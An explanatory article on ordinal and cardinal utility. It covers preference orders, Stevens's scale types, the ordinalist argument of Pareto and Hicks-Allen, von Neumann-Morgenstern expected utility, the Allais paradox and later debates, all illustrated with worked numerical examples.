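# Ordinal and Cardinal Utility: Rankings, Amounts and Coarse Categories in Human Judgement, Rating Systems and Learning Agents

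## What a ranking says about value and what a scale adds

Utility is a number that represents how much a person or other agent values an option. Economists, psychologists and philosophers use such numbers in two ways. In ordinal utility, only the order of the numbers matters. An option with a utility of 7 is better than one with a utility of 5, but the numbers don't show how much better. In cardinal utility, the differences between the numbers also matter, so we can compare the step from 5 to 7 with the step from 7 to 8.

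Economists developed the distinction in the first half of the twentieth century, but the same problem arises wherever people collect judgements of better and worse and then calculate as if these were amounts. This often happens with hotel guests' star ratings and with people's choices between two answers, which engineers use to train AI systems.

### Preference orders

An agent's preference order ranks a set of options by the relation "at least as good as", which must be complete and transitive. The relation is complete if, for any two options A and B, A is at least as good as B, B is at least as good as A, or both. It is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C. When A and B are each at least as good as the other, the agent is indifferent between them, so a preference order can contain ties.

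Real people violate both conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes someone who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct, which is a failure of completeness. Its example against transitivity is a row of a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the one before. Nobody can taste a single grain, so a drinker is indifferent between each cup and its neighbour. If her preferences were transitive, she would also be indifferent between the first cup and the thousandth, but she clearly prefers the first.

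The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. If she starts with A, she will pay to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, which leaves her with the same stamp and 30 cents less. A critic can deny the argument's assumption that a preferred swap is always worth paying some sum of money for.

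A utility function u represents a preference order when u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly if A is at least as good as B. The lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility* state the basic theorem that a relation on a finite set has such a representation if and only if it is a preference order. One such function scores each option by the number of options, itself included, that it is at least as good as. If A is at least as good as B, then by transitivity A is also at least as good as every option counted in B's score, so A's score cannot be lower. If A is strictly better than B, A's score is higher because it also counts A itself, which B's score does not.

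Some rankings of infinite sets cannot be represented by numbers. Suppose someone cares first about health and uses money only to break ties, and both vary continuously. Representing this ranking would require a separate interval of the number line for each level of health, to hold the ranking by money within that level. The intervals could not overlap, so each would contain a fraction that no other contains. This is impossible because there are uncountably many levels of health but only countably many fractions.

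### Which changes of number leave the scale intact

A preference order never determines a unique utility function. If u represents the order, so does any strictly increasing transformation of u, because it keeps every larger number larger. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) proposed classifying scales in general by this freedom, that is, by which transformations of their numbers preserve the information they represent. He was responding to a British committee that had debated for seven years whether sensation can be measured.

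| Scale | Permitted change | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any strictly increasing transformation | the order | hardness of minerals, grades of leather |
| Cardinal ("interval" in Stevens) | u' = au + b, with a above 0 | the order, and the ratio of one difference to another | temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | u' = au, with a above 0 | all of these, and the ratio of one value to another | length, weight |

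In the cardinal row, the difference u'(A) − u'(B) equals a(u(A) − u(B)), because b cancels. Dividing by another such difference cancels a, so ratios of differences stay the same. Only the zero and the unit are arbitrary. A ratio scale also has a natural zero, which utility theorists rarely need. Prospect theory, a model of risky choice that counts outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, is an exception.

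The rule that a cardinal utility function u can be replaced only by a function of the form au + b depends on a convention. Suppose an agent can compare differences in preference, and an observer chooses u so that a stronger preference for w over x than for y over z is written as u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z). If v = e^u, the same judgement can be written as v(w)/v(x) > v(y)/v(z), although v is not of the form au + b. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, call functions like u "relatively" cardinal, because the form au + b covers all the permitted changes only once the observer has decided to write the judgements as differences. They doubt that decision theory will ever get beyond relative cardinality.

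### When a statement about utilities means something

The philosopher Patrick Suppes argues in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic* that a numerical statement is empirically meaningful only if it keeps its truth value under every transformation its scale permits. "Today is twice as warm as yesterday" fails this test because it is true of 20 and 10 degrees Celsius but false of the same temperatures in Fahrenheit, 68 and 50. "Monday's rise in temperature was twice Tuesday's" passes because converting to Fahrenheit multiplies both rises by the same factor.

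We can apply the test to three holidays that a traveller scores 1, 2 and 3, from worst to best, and then rescores 1, 2 and 100. The order is the same, so for ordinal utility the two scorings are equally correct. The average of the best and worst scores is 2 on the first scoring, equal to the middle score, and 50.5 on the second, well above it. A ranking alone therefore cannot determine whether that average exceeds the middle score. For cardinal utility, at most one of the two scorings can be correct, because a change of the form au + b that keeps 1 and 2 fixed must have a = 1 and b = 0, and so it keeps 3 fixed too.

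The difference matters when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the traveller can choose between the middle holiday for certain and a coin toss between the best and the worst. If she maximises expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities, she is indifferent under the first scoring and prefers the coin toss under the second. Two travellers with identical rankings can therefore choose differently. A ranking is enough to settle some choices between lotteries. For example, a coin toss between the best and the middle holiday beats one between the middle and the worst on every increasing scoring. A ranking is also enough to choose among options without risk and to find the median option in a list, since, as Stevens pointed out, the median stays the same under every change that preserves order.

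Some cases fall between a ranking and a scale. A person may be able to rank the gaps between options without putting a size on them. Gerasimou finds that work on topics from voting to market design assumes this ability, often implicitly. If the traveller reports that the step from middle to best is larger than the step from worst to middle, she rules out 1, 2, 3 but not 1, 2, 4 or 1, 2, 100. To determine the numbers, she needs a richer set of options, such as one that includes an option she places exactly midway between two others.

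Dzhafarov, in *Empirical Meaningfulness, Measurement-Dependent Constants, and Dimensional Analysis*, objects that the test rules out less than it seems to. Any unambiguous statement that fails it can be reworded to pass by spelling out the constants that depend on the choice of scale. "Twice as warm" becomes "twice as far above the freezing point of water", which is true in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. The point is sound, and it shows that the test is useful for exposing information a statement leaves out. In the temperature example, that information is a fact anyone can check. A bare ranking of holidays leaves out the size of the gaps between them, which someone has to find out because rewording the claim does not supply it.

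### Ordered categories are coarser still

An ordered category is one of a few ranked classes, such as good, fair and poor, that does not distinguish between the options within it. Sorting options into ordered categories produces many ties, but unlike ties in a preference order, these do not show that the agent is indifferent between the options. Two hotels share the grade "good" because the grader recorded nothing finer, and a guest may strongly prefer one of them.

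Sorting options into classes loses some of the information in a ranking. A ranking of ten options without ties orders all 45 pairs. Sorting the same ten into classes of three, four and three leaves the 12 pairs within classes unordered, so it orders only 33. There are 3,628,800 ways to rank ten options without ties, but only 59,049 ways to assign them to three classes of any size.

If graders share a fixed standard for "good", a stranger can also learn from a coarse grade whether a hotel is good. Even a full ranking doesn't provide this information, because it only compares the hotels with each other, and the top hotel out of ten may still be bad.

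Whether a scale is coarse is independent of whether it is ordinal. The finishing order of a marathon with 20,000 runners is very fine but purely ordinal, since the gap between two successive places may be a tenth of a second or a minute. A thermometer that shows only the nearest ten degrees is coarse but cardinal, because its few readings are equally spaced. Leather grades are both coarse and ordinal, and a good laboratory thermometer is neither. Moving from five grades to a hundred therefore makes a scale finer without making it cardinal, and rounding a cardinal scale does not by itself reduce it to a ranking.

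Coarse categories also differ from coarse perception. The coffee drinker has a threshold rather than classes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such a person with a cardinal function u and a just noticeable difference δ: she prefers A to B if and only if u(A) − u(B) > δ. Her indifference is not transitive. Sorting the thousand cups into ten classes of a hundred restores transitivity, because "in the same class as" is a transitive relation. But it also puts a boundary between the hundredth cup and the next one, which nobody can tell apart by taste.

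### Three things that go by the name of cardinal

Writers use "cardinal" to describe a scale derived from choices under risk, a measure of how strongly someone prefers one option to another, or utility that can be compared between people. Readers can easily confuse an argument for one of these with an argument for another.

The textbook chapter *Utilities* shows how to get a scale from choices under risk. Alice prefers A to B and B to C. An interviewer offers her B for certain or a lottery over A and C, and adjusts the share of tickets that win A until she is indifferent. If that happens at 75 per cent, B lies three quarters of the way from C to A, which is 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 6 on a scale from 0 to 8. The chapter's description of B as 75 per cent as desirable as A holds only if C is scored at zero. If C scores 100 and A scores 108, which is just as legitimate, B scores 106. John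 von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices among lotteries meet certain conditions has a utility function u of this kind, unique except for the choice of zero and unit, so any au + b with a positive represents the same preferences.

Strength of preference is how much more someone values one option than another, apart from any attitude to risk. A single line of algebra can make the first sense look like this one. Suppose an agent prefers an even chance of w or z to an even chance of y or x. Then ½u(w) + ½u(z) > ½u(y) + ½u(x), which rearranges to u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z). This looks as though she prefers w to x more strongly than she prefers y to z. Baccelli and Mongin report that many economists after the war read it that way, but object, as Luce and Raiffa did in 1957, that the conditions behind the function concern only choices among lotteries and so don't give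 the differences that meaning.

The two scales can differ, as in this hypothetical case. A woman values each extra pound up to £100 exactly as much as the last, so by strength of preference £50 lies halfway between nothing and £100. She also dislikes uncertainty for its own sake and is indifferent between £40 in hand and a coin toss for £100 or nothing, so the lottery method puts £40 at the halfway point. Both scales are cardinal in the mathematical sense, but changing the zero and unit of one cannot turn it into the other. Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, argue that ordinary expected utility can already represent people like her, because her attitude to risk depends on both the value of extra money and an independent attitude to "pure risk". The two scales may still coincide, and Bouyssou and Vansnick, in *'Cardinal Utility' and Risky Choice*, give the necessary and sufficient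 conditions for this.

Strength of preference can be inferred from choices as well as from introspection. Suppes and Muriel Winet imagined a housewife who owns a toaster and a floor waxer, and who may trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. Her choice indicates which improvement she values more, without using a lottery. Baccelli and Mongin consider this the most promising of Suppes's ways to base a cardinal scale on choice. But people volunteer only for swaps they like, so to compare two changes for the worse, an experimenter must either force a trade or infer the answer from the reverse swaps.

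Cardinal scales alone do not make utilities comparable between people. Suppose Alice and Bob give the same answers to every question about lotteries. Their scales can then be identical even if Alice is delighted with her best option and Bob finds the same option miserable and the others worse, because each person's zero and unit are set arbitrarily and independently of the other's. Comparison between people also does not require cardinal utility. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, notes that models of social choice assume either ordinal or cardinal comparisons. For example, "Alice is better off than Bob" ranks their levels of well-being without measuring the gap.

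This still confuses economists. In a dispute across several blogs in 2015, David R. Henderson held that nobody can say whether an extra dollar brings a rich man less utility than it brings a poor man, because utility is ordinal. David Friedman and others replied that von Neumann and Morgenstern had shown how to construct cardinal utility. Econlib, an economics website, then quoted a 1958 paper in which William Baumol called von Neumann and Morgenstern's index "just an ordinal measure" in the older economists' sense. All of this concerned a single person's scale. Comparing the dollar's utility to the two men requires a unit common to both, and their choices among lotteries can't provide one, however many they make.

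## Why economists gave up cardinal utility and how choices under risk restored it

William Stanley Jevons, Carl Menger and Léon Walras, who founded modern price theory in the early 1870s, treated utility as an amount. Their central idea was diminishing marginal utility, meaning that the more of a good someone has, the less utility one more unit adds. The historian Ivan Moscati argues in *Measuring Utility* (2018) that they thought of measurement as physicists did, as finding how many times a unit fits into the thing measured. Lenfant explains in *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Utility Measurement*, a review of the book, that this would make their utility a ratio scale, which is stronger than a cardinal one. In the first decades of the twentieth century, economists gave up amounts and kept only a ranking. In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern used choices under risk to restore amounts,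 but only on the weaker, cardinal scale.

### The ordinalist argument

In his *Manual of Political Economy* (1906), the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto replaced amounts of utility with a scale of preferences. He put the proof that observed behaviour cannot determine the amounts in a mathematical appendix, where many readers missed it, and he never revised the rest of his theory to match. Hicks and Allen's *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value* (1934) made those revisions and gave the argument its standard form.

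The argument against cardinal utility is that economists learn what people value by watching what they choose, and choices show only an order. If we could watch someone choose between every pair of shopping baskets, we could rank the baskets. Hicks and Allen number five successive positions in such a ranking 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, then 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, and observe that nothing the person does could show that one series is more accurate than the other. Murray Rothbard, a leading figure in the Austrian school of economics that Menger founded, likewise argues in the Mises Institute's *Utility Theory* that a choice can demonstrate only that someone prefers one alternative to another.

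The ordinalists then claim that an order is enough to explain what people buy. Suppose a student has £12 to spend on coffees at £1 and sandwiches at £2, and the product xy represents her preferences, where x is the number of coffees and y the number of sandwiches. Her marginal rate of substitution is the quantity of sandwiches that would just compensate her for losing a little coffee, per unit of coffee lost. It equals the marginal utility of coffee divided by that of sandwiches, which here is y/x. She can gain by swapping one good for the other until this rate equals the price ratio, ½, which on her budget happens at six coffees and three sandwiches. Squaring her utility function multiplies both marginal utilities by 2xy, so their ratio is still y/x and she buys the same quantities.

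The amounts therefore seem to add nothing to the explanation of demand, so economists should leave them out. Lionel Robbins made this idea part of a general account of economics in his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). He defined economics as the study of how people use scarce means for competing ends, which requires only that they can rank those ends. He also denied that any scientific test could compare one person's satisfaction with another's.

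The premise about evidence is the easiest to attack. Friedman's *In Defense of Cardinal Utility* proposes an experiment on John, who prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate and chocolate to pistachio. We find the least we must pay him to eat chocolate instead of vanilla, and the least we must pay him to eat pistachio instead of chocolate. If the first payment is larger, that is evidence that he prefers vanilla to chocolate more strongly than he prefers chocolate to pistachio. Friedman adds that it isn't proof, because the flavour John is eating might change what money is worth to him.

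An ordinalist can accept the whole experiment, because the bribes show only how John ranks combinations of ice cream and money. For example, he is indifferent between vanilla alone and chocolate with £3. To get strengths of preference from this ranking, we have to assume that the value of a combination is the value of the ice cream plus the value of the money. We also have to treat that sum as the right way to represent his preferences, although a product of two other functions would represent the same ranking. So choices show only an order, as the ordinalists said, but an order over these combinations contains much more information than an order over three flavours.

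A ranking of flavours is enough to settle one comparison of gaps. John's preference for vanilla over pistachio must be greater than his preference for vanilla over chocolate, because the first gap includes the second on any scale that preserves his ranking. Friedman put this case to the economist Robert Murphy, who replies in Mises Wire's *Why Austrians Stress Ordinal Utility* that he had never considered it, and asks what magnitude is supposed to be greater. The ordinalist needs no such magnitude, because the comparison only restates that John ranks chocolate above pistachio.

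### When a ranking has a utility function

Ordinalists still used utility functions as a convenient way to record rankings, so they needed to know which rankings a utility function can represent. It can represent any ranking of a finite set of options, but not the preferences of a person who puts health first and uses money only to break ties, if health and money both vary continuously. Mathematicians call such preferences lexicographic because they work like a dictionary, which orders words by the second letter only when the first letters match.

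Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that a further condition, continuity, rules out such cases. A preference order is continuous if, whenever A is better than B, every option close enough to A is also better than every option close enough to B. Any continuous preference order over bundles of goods has a continuous utility function. The health-first ranking is not continuous. Given the same health, she prefers £1,000 to nothing, but lowering her health in the £1,000 option by any amount makes it the worse of the two.

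When more of each good is always better, continuity lets us give every basket a utility. We find the basket with equal numbers of coffees and sandwiches that the student likes exactly as much, and use the number of each as the utility. For six coffees and three sandwiches, this is about 4.24, the square root of 18. Very small equal baskets are worse than the one we are scoring and very large ones are better, so continuity guarantees that some equal basket in between is exactly as good. With lexicographic preferences the search fails, because the student is never indifferent between two different baskets.

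Continuity is sufficient for a utility function but not necessary. A ranking has a utility function if there is a countable set of options with at least one member between any two options that differ in rank, or tied with one of them. The health-first ranking has no such set, because it would need a separate member for each of the uncountably many levels of health. If doctors record health in ten whole grades instead, a utility function for the same priorities is the grade plus m/(1 + m), where m is the person's money in pounds. The money term stays below 1, so it can never make up for a lower grade.

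### What the ordinalists gave up

The law of diminishing marginal utility was the most prominent idea economists lost when they gave up cardinal utility. Each function in this table represents the student's preferences between baskets containing some of both goods and implies the same purchases at every set of prices.

| Utility function | Sandwiches that compensate for a little less coffee, per unit | As she gets more coffee, its marginal utility | As she gets more sandwiches, coffee's marginal utility |
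|---|---|---|---|
| (xy)² | y/x | rises | rises |
| xy | y/x | stays the same | rises |
| log(xy) | y/x | falls | stays the same |
| −1/(xy) | y/x | falls | falls |

If only her ranking counts, the claim that her marginal utility of coffee diminishes is neither true nor false. The last column shows the same problem for the old test of whether two goods are complementary, like tea and milk, or compete with each other. Pareto and the British economist Francis Edgeworth had called goods complementary if more of one raises the marginal utility of the other. By that definition, coffee and sandwiches complement each other in the first two rows and compete in the last. Hicks and Allen conclude that the definition becomes ambiguous once we stop treating utility as measurable.

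Hicks and Allen replaced diminishing marginal utility with a principle about substitution. If we keep taking coffee away from the student and compensating her with sandwiches, we must give her more sandwiches for each coffee than for the one before. This is a claim about her ranking, so it holds in every row of the table. They argued from market behaviour that if the compensation fell instead, a consumer whose rate of substitution matched the price ratio would be at her worst point and would do better by trading further. We can also ask how fast the compensation rises. Hicks and Allen thought economists had rarely had the courage to ask how fast marginal utility falls.

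The new principle lacks the psychological content of the old one. Jevons's claim that an extra unit adds less utility described something people can recognise in themselves, and people still report differences in how strongly they prefer things. Friedman says his preference for chocolate over vanilla feels weaker than his preference for a favourite third flavour over either, and much weaker than his preference for his house not burning down. He also thinks students grasp diminishing marginal utility more easily than the shape of an indifference curve, the line joining baskets of goods that a person likes equally.

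Giving up cardinal utility also affected arguments about policy. Edgeworth had defended measurable utility partly because theories of taxation depended on it. Hicks and Allen answered that economists could keep those theories as special cases if they openly added an ethical assumption. The case for taxing the rich more heavily would then rest on a stated view about fairness instead of a measurement of how much utility each taxpayer gets from a pound.

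### From a ranking of lotteries to a scale

The ordinalists had shown that amounts are unnecessary when people know what they will get. Under risk, a ranking of the outcomes leaves most choices undecided. Von Neumann and Morgenstern kept the ordinalist method and changed what people rank. Their agent ranks lotteries, and the ranking meets four conditions, or axioms. The first two, completeness and transitivity, make it a preference order. The other two are:

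- Continuity: if a lottery L is better than M and M is better than N, then for some probability p strictly between 0 and 1 the agent is indifferent between M and a lottery that gives L with probability p and N otherwise.
- Independence: L is at least as good as M exactly if, for any third lottery N and any probability p above zero, a p chance of L and otherwise N is at least as good as a p chance of M and otherwise N.

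The theorem is that an agent satisfies all four if and only if there is a function u on the outcomes such that she ranks lotteries by the expected value of u. This function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

The proof derives the utilities from the agent's preferences between lotteries. Let A be the best and C the worst of a finite set of outcomes. Independence implies that a lottery between A and C gets better as the chance of A rises. Continuity implies that the agent finds each outcome X exactly as good as a lottery with some chance u(X) of A, and C otherwise. Independence also allows us to replace each prize in any lottery with its equivalent lottery between A and C without changing how good the whole is. The result is a single lottery between A and C, in which the total chance of A is the average of the u(X), weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes. This average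 is the original lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher one.

The traveller from the previous section ranks holiday A above B and B above C, and we can set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. An interviewer questions her as in Alice's case and finds that she is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with a 0.7 chance of A and a 0.3 chance of C. The lottery's expected utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so u(B) = 0.7.

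From this one answer we can work out what she should choose in cases we never asked her about. Suppose one travel agent offers a 30 per cent chance of A, a 50 per cent chance of B and a 20 per cent chance of C, and another offers a 90 per cent chance of B and a 10 per cent chance of C. The first offer has an expected utility of 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65 and the second 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so she should take the first. If she had been indifferent at 0.8 instead of 0.7, the first offer would have an expected utility of 0.70 and the second 0.72, so she should take the second. The two offers tie when u(B) is 0.75.

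The traveller only ranked lotteries and never said how much better one holiday is than another, so the theorem's input is as ordinal as Pareto's. Lenfant distinguishes two functions in the result. One scores whole lotteries, and any increasing transformation of it records her choices just as well. The other scores outcomes, and the average of its values, weighted by probability, must give the lottery scores, so we can choose only its zero and unit freely. This is why William Baumol could call his 1958 paper *The Cardinal Utility Which Is Ordinal*.

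### Are the axioms reasonable?

Critics have tested the axioms both as descriptions of what people do and as standards of rationality, and an axiom may fail one test but pass the other.

Completeness looks doubtful when the options are very different. Suppose a graduate cannot say whether she would rather be a lawyer or a violinist. If she were indifferent, adding £100 to the lawyer's salary should tip the balance, but it doesn't. She seems not to have ranked the two careers at all, even as equals. An economist who identifies preference with choice will answer that the career she ends up in is the one she prefers. But she might choose it by tossing a coin, and it would be rash to infer a preference from the result. The psychological evidence on how people handle such choices comes later.

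Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that one might doubt this axiom, and Robert Aumann published a version of the theory without it in 1962. In later versions, a set of utility functions replaces the single one, and the decision-maker prefers one lottery to another only when it has higher expected utility under every function in the set. Suppose the traveller can say only that B lies somewhere between 0.6 and 0.8. Her choice between the two travel agents is then undecided, because which offer is better depends on whether B is above or below 0.75. But she still prefers the first agent's offer, now worth between 0.6 and 0.7, to a coin toss between A and C, worth 0.5. Weakening completeness therefore makes the utility scale less precise, but the scale is still enough to settle many choices.

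The transitivity axiom raises the problems already described for rankings without risk, and an example from Murphy shows that it is also hard to test. If John picks vanilla ice cream over chocolate, chocolate over pistachio and later pistachio over vanilla, Murphy says that his preferences must have changed between the choices. No observation could then contradict the axiom, so it predicts nothing about which flavour John will pick next.

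The standard challenge to the continuity axiom compares a trivial gain with death. Almost everyone prefers £2 to £1, and £1 to dying. The axiom implies that, at some small enough chance of death, a gamble between £2 and death is exactly as good as £1 for certain. Many people insist that no chance is small enough, yet they cross busy roads to buy something a little cheaper, and each crossing carries some chance of death. Someone can also accept the axiom and still value life highly. If she is indifferent when the chance of death is one in a billion, then on her utility scale the gap between £1 and death is 999,999,999 times the gap between £1 and £2.

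Someone could still give survival absolute priority, as the health-first ranking does. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that without continuity the other axioms lead to a list of utilities, which the agent compares in order, using each one only to break ties in those before it. But nearly every action slightly changes one's chance of dying, so two options would almost never tie on survival and money would almost never affect the choice. Few people live like that, so the objection to continuity seems to me weaker than it first looks.

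### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais challenged the independence axiom with two questions. Conversable Economist's *The Allais Paradox Revisited* (2022) describes them. People first choose between 100 million for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 500 million, an 89 per cent chance of 100 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11 per cent chance of 100 million and a 10 per cent chance of 500 million, with nothing otherwise in either case. Many people take the certain 100 million in the first question and the 500 million gamble in the second.

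No utility function fits both answers. We can see why by imagining that each option is a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question, safe | 100 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| First question, risky | nothing | 500 million | 100 million |
| Second question, safer | 100 million | 100 million | nothing |
| Second question, riskier | nothing | 500 million | nothing |

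Within each question, both options pay the same on tickets 12 to 100. Without that column, the two questions are identical. Independence implies that the column should make no difference, so anyone who plays safe in the first question should also do so in the second. Playing safe in the first question implies that 0.11u(100) is greater than 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0), whereas taking the risk in the second implies that it is smaller.

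A simpler version on the website Read the Sequences shows the same conflict. Most people prefer $24,000 for certain to a 33/34 chance of $27,000, but prefer a 33 per cent chance of $27,000 to a 34 per cent chance of $24,000. The second pair is the first pair with a 34 per cent chance of getting to play.

One reply is that people make a mistake here and would correct it on reflection. Leonard Savage, who extended expected utility to cases without known probabilities, gave the usual answers at first. After laying the options out as tickets, he decided that he had erred and changed his second answer. Savage had restated independence as the sure-thing principle, under which events that give the same result for two options should not affect the choice between them. *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory* (Moscati, 2016) reports that this principle persuaded Paul Samuelson, who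 had been a severe critic of expected utility in the spring of 1950. Samuelson's own argument for it was that goods such as coffee and sandwiches can complement each other because a person consumes them together, but she will receive only one of the prizes in a lottery.

Allais would have denied that his respondents were confused. Mongin (2019) stresses in *The Allais paradox* that Allais offered the choices as an argument about "the rational man" rather than the "real man". Allais thought a reasonable person may value certainty for its own sake, and so may care about how a lottery's prizes and probabilities fit together as a whole.

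Defenders of independence can point out that this attitude leads people to change their plans. Suppose that, before choosing, a woman with the usual answers learns that her ticket is between 1 and 11. Both questions then become the same choice between 100 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of 500 million. Whichever she picks, she departs from one of her original answers, and she might even pay to do so. Her best response is to make a plan at the start and keep to it. This policy is coherent, but it requires her to act against what she would now prefer.

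Another way to save the axiom is to describe the outcomes more finely. Winning nothing is more disappointing after turning down a certain 100 million than in the second question, where it is the likely result. If these are different outcomes, they can have different utilities and the contradiction disappears. This is psychologically plausible, but if we may redescribe outcomes whenever someone breaks the axiom, no choice can count against it. The defence therefore needs a limit on which differences matter.

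Other theorists give up independence and keep the utilities. John Quiggin proposed such a theory in 1982, and the philosopher Lara Buchak has since argued that agents who follow a theory of this kind can be fully rational. The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds the gain in utility from each step up to a better one, weighted by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. Suppose the weight is the square of the chance, and that nothing, 100 million and 500 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. In the first question, the safe option is worth 1 and the gamble 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901, so she plays safe. In the second, the safer option is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and the riskier one 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, so she takes the riskier one, and both choices match the usual answers.

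Murphy argues from the paradox that people who give the usual answers make it impossible to assign cardinal numbers to sums of money. That is true within von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, but in the weighted theory such people have a cardinal utility function too, although the simple way of reading it off no longer works. When the traveller is indifferent between B and a 0.7 chance of A, B's utility is 0.49 under the squared weights, not 0.7. We can therefore work out her utilities from the interview only if we already know how she treats probabilities.

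### What the number means

Von Neumann and Morgenstern denied that their cardinal function had any normative significance, as Quiggin recalls in *Expected utility* (2002), and Savage warned readers not to confuse it with the "now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations." On this reading, u(B) = 0.7 describes only the traveller's choices among gambles.

There was already a rival way to reach a cardinal scale. Pareto had assumed, inconsistently with his own ordinalism, that people can compare changes, for example whether going from C to B is a greater improvement than going from B to A. In 1936 Franz Alt worked out the necessary and sufficient conditions for such comparisons to yield a utility function in which only the zero and unit are arbitrary. Roughly, improvements have to add up, so if each of two successive improvements matches its counterpart in another sequence, the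 combined improvements must match too. Lenfant quotes von Neumann and Morgenstern's contention that lotteries provide a "natural" operation that restricts the utility numbers exactly as much as Pareto's comparisons do. It does, but the two scales can still differ, as they did for the woman who was indifferent between £40 and a coin toss for £100.

Daniel Ellsberg drew this distinction in 1954. He argued that what we measure depends on the operation we use, so numbers obtained from gambles and numbers obtained from comparing satisfactions are different quantities, though both are called utility. Economists of the time largely came to agree. Robert Strotz wrote that "measurement is always invented and never discovered", and Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman treated utilities as tools for prediction. In an early experiment, for example, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee held the odds of a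 gamble fixed and varied the prize until a subject was as likely to accept the gamble as to refuse it. They repeated this at other odds to build a utility curve for each subject. They could then use the curve to predict the subject's other choices, whether or not it also described a feeling.

In *Cardinal utility in welfare economics and in the theory of risk-taking*, Harsanyi (1953) argued instead that cardinal utility rests on the same principle in both fields. He attributed apparent differences to special circumstances, such as the irrationality of gamblers. He reasoned that someone who judges a distribution of income impartially judges it as if they might turn out to be anyone in it, and so faces a kind of lottery. He later built a theorem on social welfare around this idea.

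The risks people run for something are usually a fair guide to how much they want it, which is a good everyday reason to side with Harsanyi. But a person's willingness to gamble also depends on their attitude to uncertainty, just as Friedman's bribes reflect the value of money as well as the preference for a flavour. Gambles and bribes are both evidence about strength of preference, but neither measures it without a further assumption.

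Friedman and Murphy recently debated how much von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem can prove. Murphy, in the Mises Wire article, says it shows only that a consistent person chooses as if she were maximising an amount. He compares her to someone choosing between piles of coins and notes. If this person always took the pile worth more, we could assign 1 util to a penny, 5 to a nickel and 2,000 to a $20 bill, and predict every choice, but we would not have discovered utils in the person's head. People might not always take the pile worth more, since a thirsty customer at a vending machine might prefer three quarters to a dollar bill. Friedman replies that the sensible test is whether cardinal utility predicts choices under risk better than ordinal utility, which predicts almost none of them.

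Murphy is right that the theorem alone does not establish a psychological magnitude. He also argues that utility's arbitrary zero and unit should have ended hopes of finding one, but this argument is much weaker, because temperature in Fahrenheit has an arbitrary zero and unit too. He replies that temperature has an absolute zero and reflects the motion of molecules, and asks whether a dead man has zero utility. Friedman suggests that anyone who wants a zero could use the point at which a person is indifferent between living and dying, so that someone under torture might fall below it. But a cardinal scale does not need a natural zero. We have confidence in temperature because mercury, gas and electrical thermometers agree closely, though they work in different ways. The comparable evidence for utility would be agreement between measurements based on gambles, bribes, swaps and people's own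 reports. Whether these agree has to be tested by experiment, because a representation theorem cannot show it.

Philosophers have a parallel debate about what preference is. On the mentalistic view, to prefer an option is to judge it better or want it more. On the behavioural view, still common in economics, it is to choose the option or be disposed to choose it. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends the behavioural view, partly because it lets economists apply the same theory to people who deliberate, people who act from habit, and even rats and pigeons. Her main argument is that it is implausible that people have a separate attitude to each of the detailed cases decision theory distinguishes. We explain someone's drink by saying that she wanted coffee, but the theory needs a preference for coffee in the morning, when she is not running late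 and there is enough left for her flatmate. Thoma thinks we should record people's choices in detail and then infer the simpler desires behind them. Her view leaves room for strength of preference, but we would have to infer it from the pattern of choices because we can't read it directly off u.

Moscati (2023), in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, reports that there is still no consensus on whether the utility function corresponds to anything in the mind.

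### Assumptions between a ranking and a scale

Michael Mandler, in *Cardinality versus Ordinality* (2006), rejects the assumption, common in this debate, that we must choose between a bare ranking and a full cardinal scale. He starts with sets of utility functions and asks how much measurement an assumption about them requires. Some assumptions admit more functions than a cardinal scale does and fewer than a bare ranking does.

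His main example is concavity, a precise form of diminishing marginal utility. A function is concave if the utility of the average of two baskets is never below the average of their utilities. Assuming concavity rules out two of the four functions for coffee and sandwiches, xy and (xy)². The other two, log(xy) and −1/(xy), are both concave, so the assumption leaves both possible even though they differ by more than a change of zero and unit.

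This is enough to recover part of what the ordinalists gave up. Suppose the student is indifferent between two coffees with eight sandwiches and eight coffees with two sandwiches. If her utility is concave, five of each must be at least as good as either basket, because the utility of the mixed basket can't be below the average of the other two, which are equal. So concavity explains why she prefers mixed baskets, and why she demands more and more sandwiches for each coffee she loses. Hicks and Allen had to assume that principle, and admitted that assuming it everywhere was a serious step. Mandler explains it by the psychological fact that extra units add less, without supposing that anyone can say how much less.

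Concavity also settles some choices under risk, if the same utility function applies to them. Anyone whose utility for money is concave will find £50 for certain at least as good as a coin toss between £100 and nothing. To tell whether she should accept £40 instead of the toss, we need the full scale, because the answer depends on how sharply her utility curves.

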